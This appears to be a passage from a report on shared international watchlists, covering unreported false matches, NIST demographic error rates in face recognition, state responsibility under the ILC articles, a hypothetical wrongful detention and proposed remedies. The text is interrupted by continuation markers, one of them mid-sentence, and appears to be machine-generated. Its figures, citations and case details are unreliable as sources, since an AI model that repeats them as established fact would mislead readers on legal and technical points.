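An agency that adds a watchlist entry learns that the entry is causing false positives only if the officers who act on the hits report back. In the United States, a police officer who stops a driver whose details resemble an entry gets an alert to phone the Threat Screening Center, where an analyst works out whether the driver is the listed person. Nearly half of the police organizations GAO interviewed said officers sometimes didn't call. When that happens, the Center doesn't learn whether the match was correct.

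GAO chose those bodies from four states, so the share may differ elsewhere. It also found that the FBI had not tried to find out how consistently police report. According to The Washington Times (2026), state, local and tribal police account for about 5% of law enforcement encounters with listed people. The missing calls may partly explain this low figure.

Reporting is likely to be worse between countries. A foreign officer who has released the wrong person has little reason to tell another government, and may have no channel for doing so.

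Unreported errors can make a bad entry look good. Suppose state A lists a man under a common name, and over a year other countries stop 40 travellers because of the entry. Officers release 39 of them after questioning and report nothing. The fortieth is the man A wants, so they arrest him and tell A. In A's records the entry has produced one hit and one arrest, although 97.5% of the stops were mistakes. A full set of reports would give A a reason to add a date of birth or a photograph. A also bears none of the burden of the 39 stops, so it has little incentive to look for them.

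### Why a test in one country may not hold in another

Governments could rely less on reports from the border if they tested a system thoroughly before using it. Such testing has limits for face recognition, because it depends on learned models and its error rates vary greatly with the people it is used on.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from many developers. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, NIST measures false matches by comparing good-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Each algorithm scores how similar the two portraits are, and NIST sets one threshold per algorithm, at a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000 comparisons.

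NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives detailed results for an algorithm by the company Innovatrics, for which that threshold is a score of about 30.7. The last column below is calculated from NIST's rates. If comparisons are independent and each has a false match rate *f*, a search of *N* people produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

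| Group | False match rate per comparison | Chance of a false match in a search of 100 people from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6% |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 | 39% |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 75% |

The rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men, with the same software and threshold. A border agency could test this algorithm on young men in Warsaw, find it highly accurate, and pass it to a partner in Nairobi, where it would often mistake one young woman for another.

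These figures describe one algorithm, which Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, and newer ones may do better. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a NIST scientist's talk from June 2026, still used them to show how much rates can vary. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data matters. The formula also fails for algorithms that do not compare the new face with each stored one separately, so NIST tests database searches directly.

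In one such test, the threshold produced a false match in one of every 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database. For East Asian women, one algorithm's rate was one in 16. Part of the gap arose because the database held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more people to wrongly match her with. Two countries with identical software and similar travellers can therefore get different error rates if their watchlists contain different people.

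NIST advises agencies to test the system they will run and to set the match threshold for the group with the most false matches. This protects that group but makes the system miss more of the people officials are looking for. A separate threshold for each group would avoid some of those misses, but a system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph.

Human review helps less than it might seem to. Grother notes that software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the reviewer is tired, hurried or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group, and all three may be true of a border officer.

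### When a state answers for helping another

If a shared system harms someone, international law determines which governments are responsible to each other for it. The main text is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts treat many of these articles as customary law, which binds all states, even though the articles are not a treaty. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when its conduct breaches one of its international obligations, not merely its own constitution.

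Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers a state that helps another commit a wrongful act. The helper is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which works on legal redress for victims of war, the International Law Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend its assistance to lead to the act. The help need not have been essential, but it must have contributed significantly.

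A government that shares a watchlist entry will often avoid responsibility because it does not meet the knowledge condition. It may not know that the recipient will detain the person, or that the recipient's prisons use torture. Lawyers disagree about whether deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowing them. If it does not, a government has a legal reason not to ask what its partners do with its entries.

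A state can also avoid responsibility for helping another state expel a refugee when their treaty obligations differ. Suppose state C has joined the UN refugee convention and state A has not. If C expels a recognised refugee because of A's watchlist entry, C breaches the convention, but A is not responsible under Article 16 for helping because the convention does not bind A. If instead A has joined and C has not, the expulsion does not breach any obligation C has under the convention, so A has not assisted a wrongful act.

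Article 16 therefore applies only where the two states' obligations overlap. They overlap widely on torture but much less on data retention, automated decisions or the right to see one's file, where many governments have accepted no international duty.

Moynihan (2016) notes that the question has already arisen over states that helped the United States with rendition, the secret transfer of terrorism suspects for questioning. Nolte and Aust describe the political dilemmas that such cases created for Canada and some EU states, which are close American allies.

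### Several governments and organisations responsible together

When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 allows an injured state to hold each of them responsible, although it cannot recover more in total than the damage it suffered. States that pay can seek contributions from the others. The rule suits a joint operation, such as two police forces making an unlawful arrest together. It fits a shared database less well, because listing a person and detaining them are different acts, which different states may commit years apart.

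The Commission wrote parallel articles for international organisations in 2011. Under Article 14, an organisation that helps a state commit a wrongful act is responsible on the same two conditions as a state would be, and Article 48 corresponds to Article 47 of the articles on states. But the second condition is harder to meet for an organisation. The UN and Interpol have not joined the main human rights treaties, so a claimant would have to rely on customary law or the organisation's own rules. Even a good claim may fail in a national court because the organisation is immune, as US courts have held Interpol to be.

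Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, tried to fill the gap left by Article 47. They start from the injury instead of the act. If several states or organisations commit wrongful acts that together cause one indivisible injury, they share responsibility for it, and each may be liable for the whole. The principles would suit a wrongful detention caused by one state's unlawful listing and another's unlawful arrest.

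The principles apply only when each party has breached an international obligation of its own, so a careless listing that broke no international rule would not count, however much it contributed. No government has to follow the principles, in which Nollkaemper and colleagues build on existing law but sometimes interpret it in new ways. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), a critical reply, argues that they make the subject more complex than it already is.

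Finding a court is harder still. Nollkaemper's *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility* argues that international law increasingly recognises shared responsibility, while international courts remain poorly equipped to decide such cases. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Since a 1954 case about gold looted from Rome, it has also refused to decide a claim if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not a party to the case. A claim under Article 16 nearly always requires such a judgment, because the court can't find that A helped C do wrong without finding that C did wrong.

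### One false hit and three parties

Suppose state A lists a man for raising money for a group it considers terrorist. The entry contains only his name and year of birth. A schoolteacher from another country, with a similar name and the same year of birth, lands in state C. Software from B, a private company, matches him to the entry. Officers in C hold him for nine days before they ask A for a photograph and see that they have the wrong man.

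C's duties are the clearest. The main treaty on civil and political rights forbids arbitrary detention, requires officers to tell people why they are arresting them, and gives anyone unlawfully detained a right to compensation. A's entry doesn't excuse C from these duties, since C's own officers made the arrest. The teacher can sue in C's courts. If he loses, he may be able to go to a regional human rights court or, if C has accepted its complaints procedure, to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose findings are not binding in the way a court judgment is.

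The case of Khaled El-Masri suggests that this route can work, though slowly. Macedonian border police detained El-Masri, a German whose name resembled that of an al-Qaida suspect, on the last day of 2003. They held him in a hotel for 23 days and handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for his detention, his transfer and the abuse he suffered at Skopje airport, and awarded him €60,000. American courts had already dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it could have exposed state secrets.

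The teacher would have similar trouble with A. A ought to keep its entries accurate and specific enough to identify the right person, but that duty may exist only in A's own law. Human rights treaties mainly protect people in a state's territory or under its control, and neither applied to the teacher. C's courts would normally give A immunity, so the teacher would have to sue in A's courts, which may refuse to examine secret evidence.

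Suing can still affect the entry. According to GAO, if someone who has applied for redress over the US watchlist also sues, the relevant agencies have ten days to send the Threat Screening Center any new information. Officials may then remove the person from the list without a court judgment. This would not help the teacher, because he was never on the list.

B owes C whatever their contract promises, such as a stated error rate. B may also owe the teacher a duty of care or duties under data protection law, depending on the country. He could sue where B is based or where he suffered the harm. But B would reply that the software reported a possible match, as C had configured it to, and that C's officers chose to detain him. To rebut this, the teacher would need the threshold, logs and test results, which B and C hold.

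Article 16 probably adds nothing to his case, because A did not know that C would jail a man without checking a photograph. That might change if C had made the same mistake many times and told A about it. The 2020 principles would make A and C share responsibility if A had breached an international obligation of its own. They would not cover B, since they apply only to states and international organisations.

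Fault is divided differently if the match was right but the listing was wrong. Suppose the teacher really is the man in the entry, but A listed him because of a false tip. B's software then worked correctly, and C's officers made a more understandable mistake. Most of the fault lies with A, which is also the party he is least able to sue.

### Testing the proposed remedies

Under **joint liability**, each party would be liable for the whole injury, so the teacher could sue C without proving who caused what. C could then recover a share from A or B. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that Europol and a member state are jointly liable for unlawful data processing during their cooperation. Marián Kočner, a Slovak businessman whose private messages had leaked, brought the case. He received €2,000 and did not have to show whether Europol or the member state had leaked the messages.

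Europol and Slovakia had a common legislature and a common court, which most governments that share watchlists lack. A state could also respond to joint liability by sharing fewer entries. That would help if the state withheld its weakest entries, but it might withhold urgent warnings too. The ETIAS rules stop short of joint liability, since they excuse a state or agency that can show it did not cause the harm.

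A single complaints body would address the teacher's most basic problem, which is not knowing whom to ask. Interpol's Commission comes closest, but its orders bind only Interpol. A stronger body would need to see secret evidence from every participating state, which few governments would allow.

The Schengen Information System has a more modest solution that lets a person bring a claim about an alert in any participating state, whichever state entered it. The states have promised to enforce each other's final decisions. Governments that don't trust each other's courts enough to do this could at least set up a common office to receive complaints, trace the entry and give the responsible authority a deadline. The person might still get an uninformative answer, but would no longer have to guess which government to write to.

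So that corrections can reach copied entries, every entry could carry a permanent number, the name of the state that made it and an expiry date. A correction could then go to everyone who had received the entry, and the entry would lapse unless that state renewed it. Expiry is more robust than correction because it works even if nobody notices the mistake.

Governments could also stop copying entries and query the original each time, so that a deletion took effect everywhere at once. But the listing state would then see who was travelling where. Neither method removes the reports that officers wrote after earlier stops, or forces a partner to drop suspicions that it says it holds independently. The United States said it held such suspicions about Maher Arar. Neither method would help the teacher much either, because A's entry correctly describes someone else. He would need a record that distinguishes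 him from that man, which means more governments would store his data.

A useful mandatory outcome report could simply give the entry number, whether the traveller was the listed person, and what officers did. Such reports would have revealed the 39 mistaken stops in the earlier example. They would also make it harder for governments to plead ignorance later under Article 16, which is a good reason to require them but probably also why governments would resist.

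A report can be dangerous because it also reveals where someone is. If A lists a dissident and C confirms that he landed on Tuesday, C has carried out surveillance for A. States could send only totals for each entry after a delay, but a total of one still reveals that the person was there. An independent body should receive the reports on refugees and others at risk from the listing state, and pass on nothing that identifies a place or date. Governments could start with reports of mistaken identity, which are safer for the listed person because they concern somebody else.

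The best evidence that suspending a state for misuse can work comes from Interpol, where one country stopped sending improper notices while under supervision. A shared system can suspend a state's right to add entries but still let it search, so its border officers can still find dangerous people. goTravel has no shared list, so suspending a state would require a remote shutdown, which the software lacks.

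Suspension also requires proof of misuse, so someone has to collect outcomes. Even with proof, governments will find it easier to suspend a small state than one that supplies many entries. If outcome reports showed that a tenth of American listings were wrong, few partners would stop using the American watchlist, because they would lose the correct listings too and risk a quarrel with Washington.
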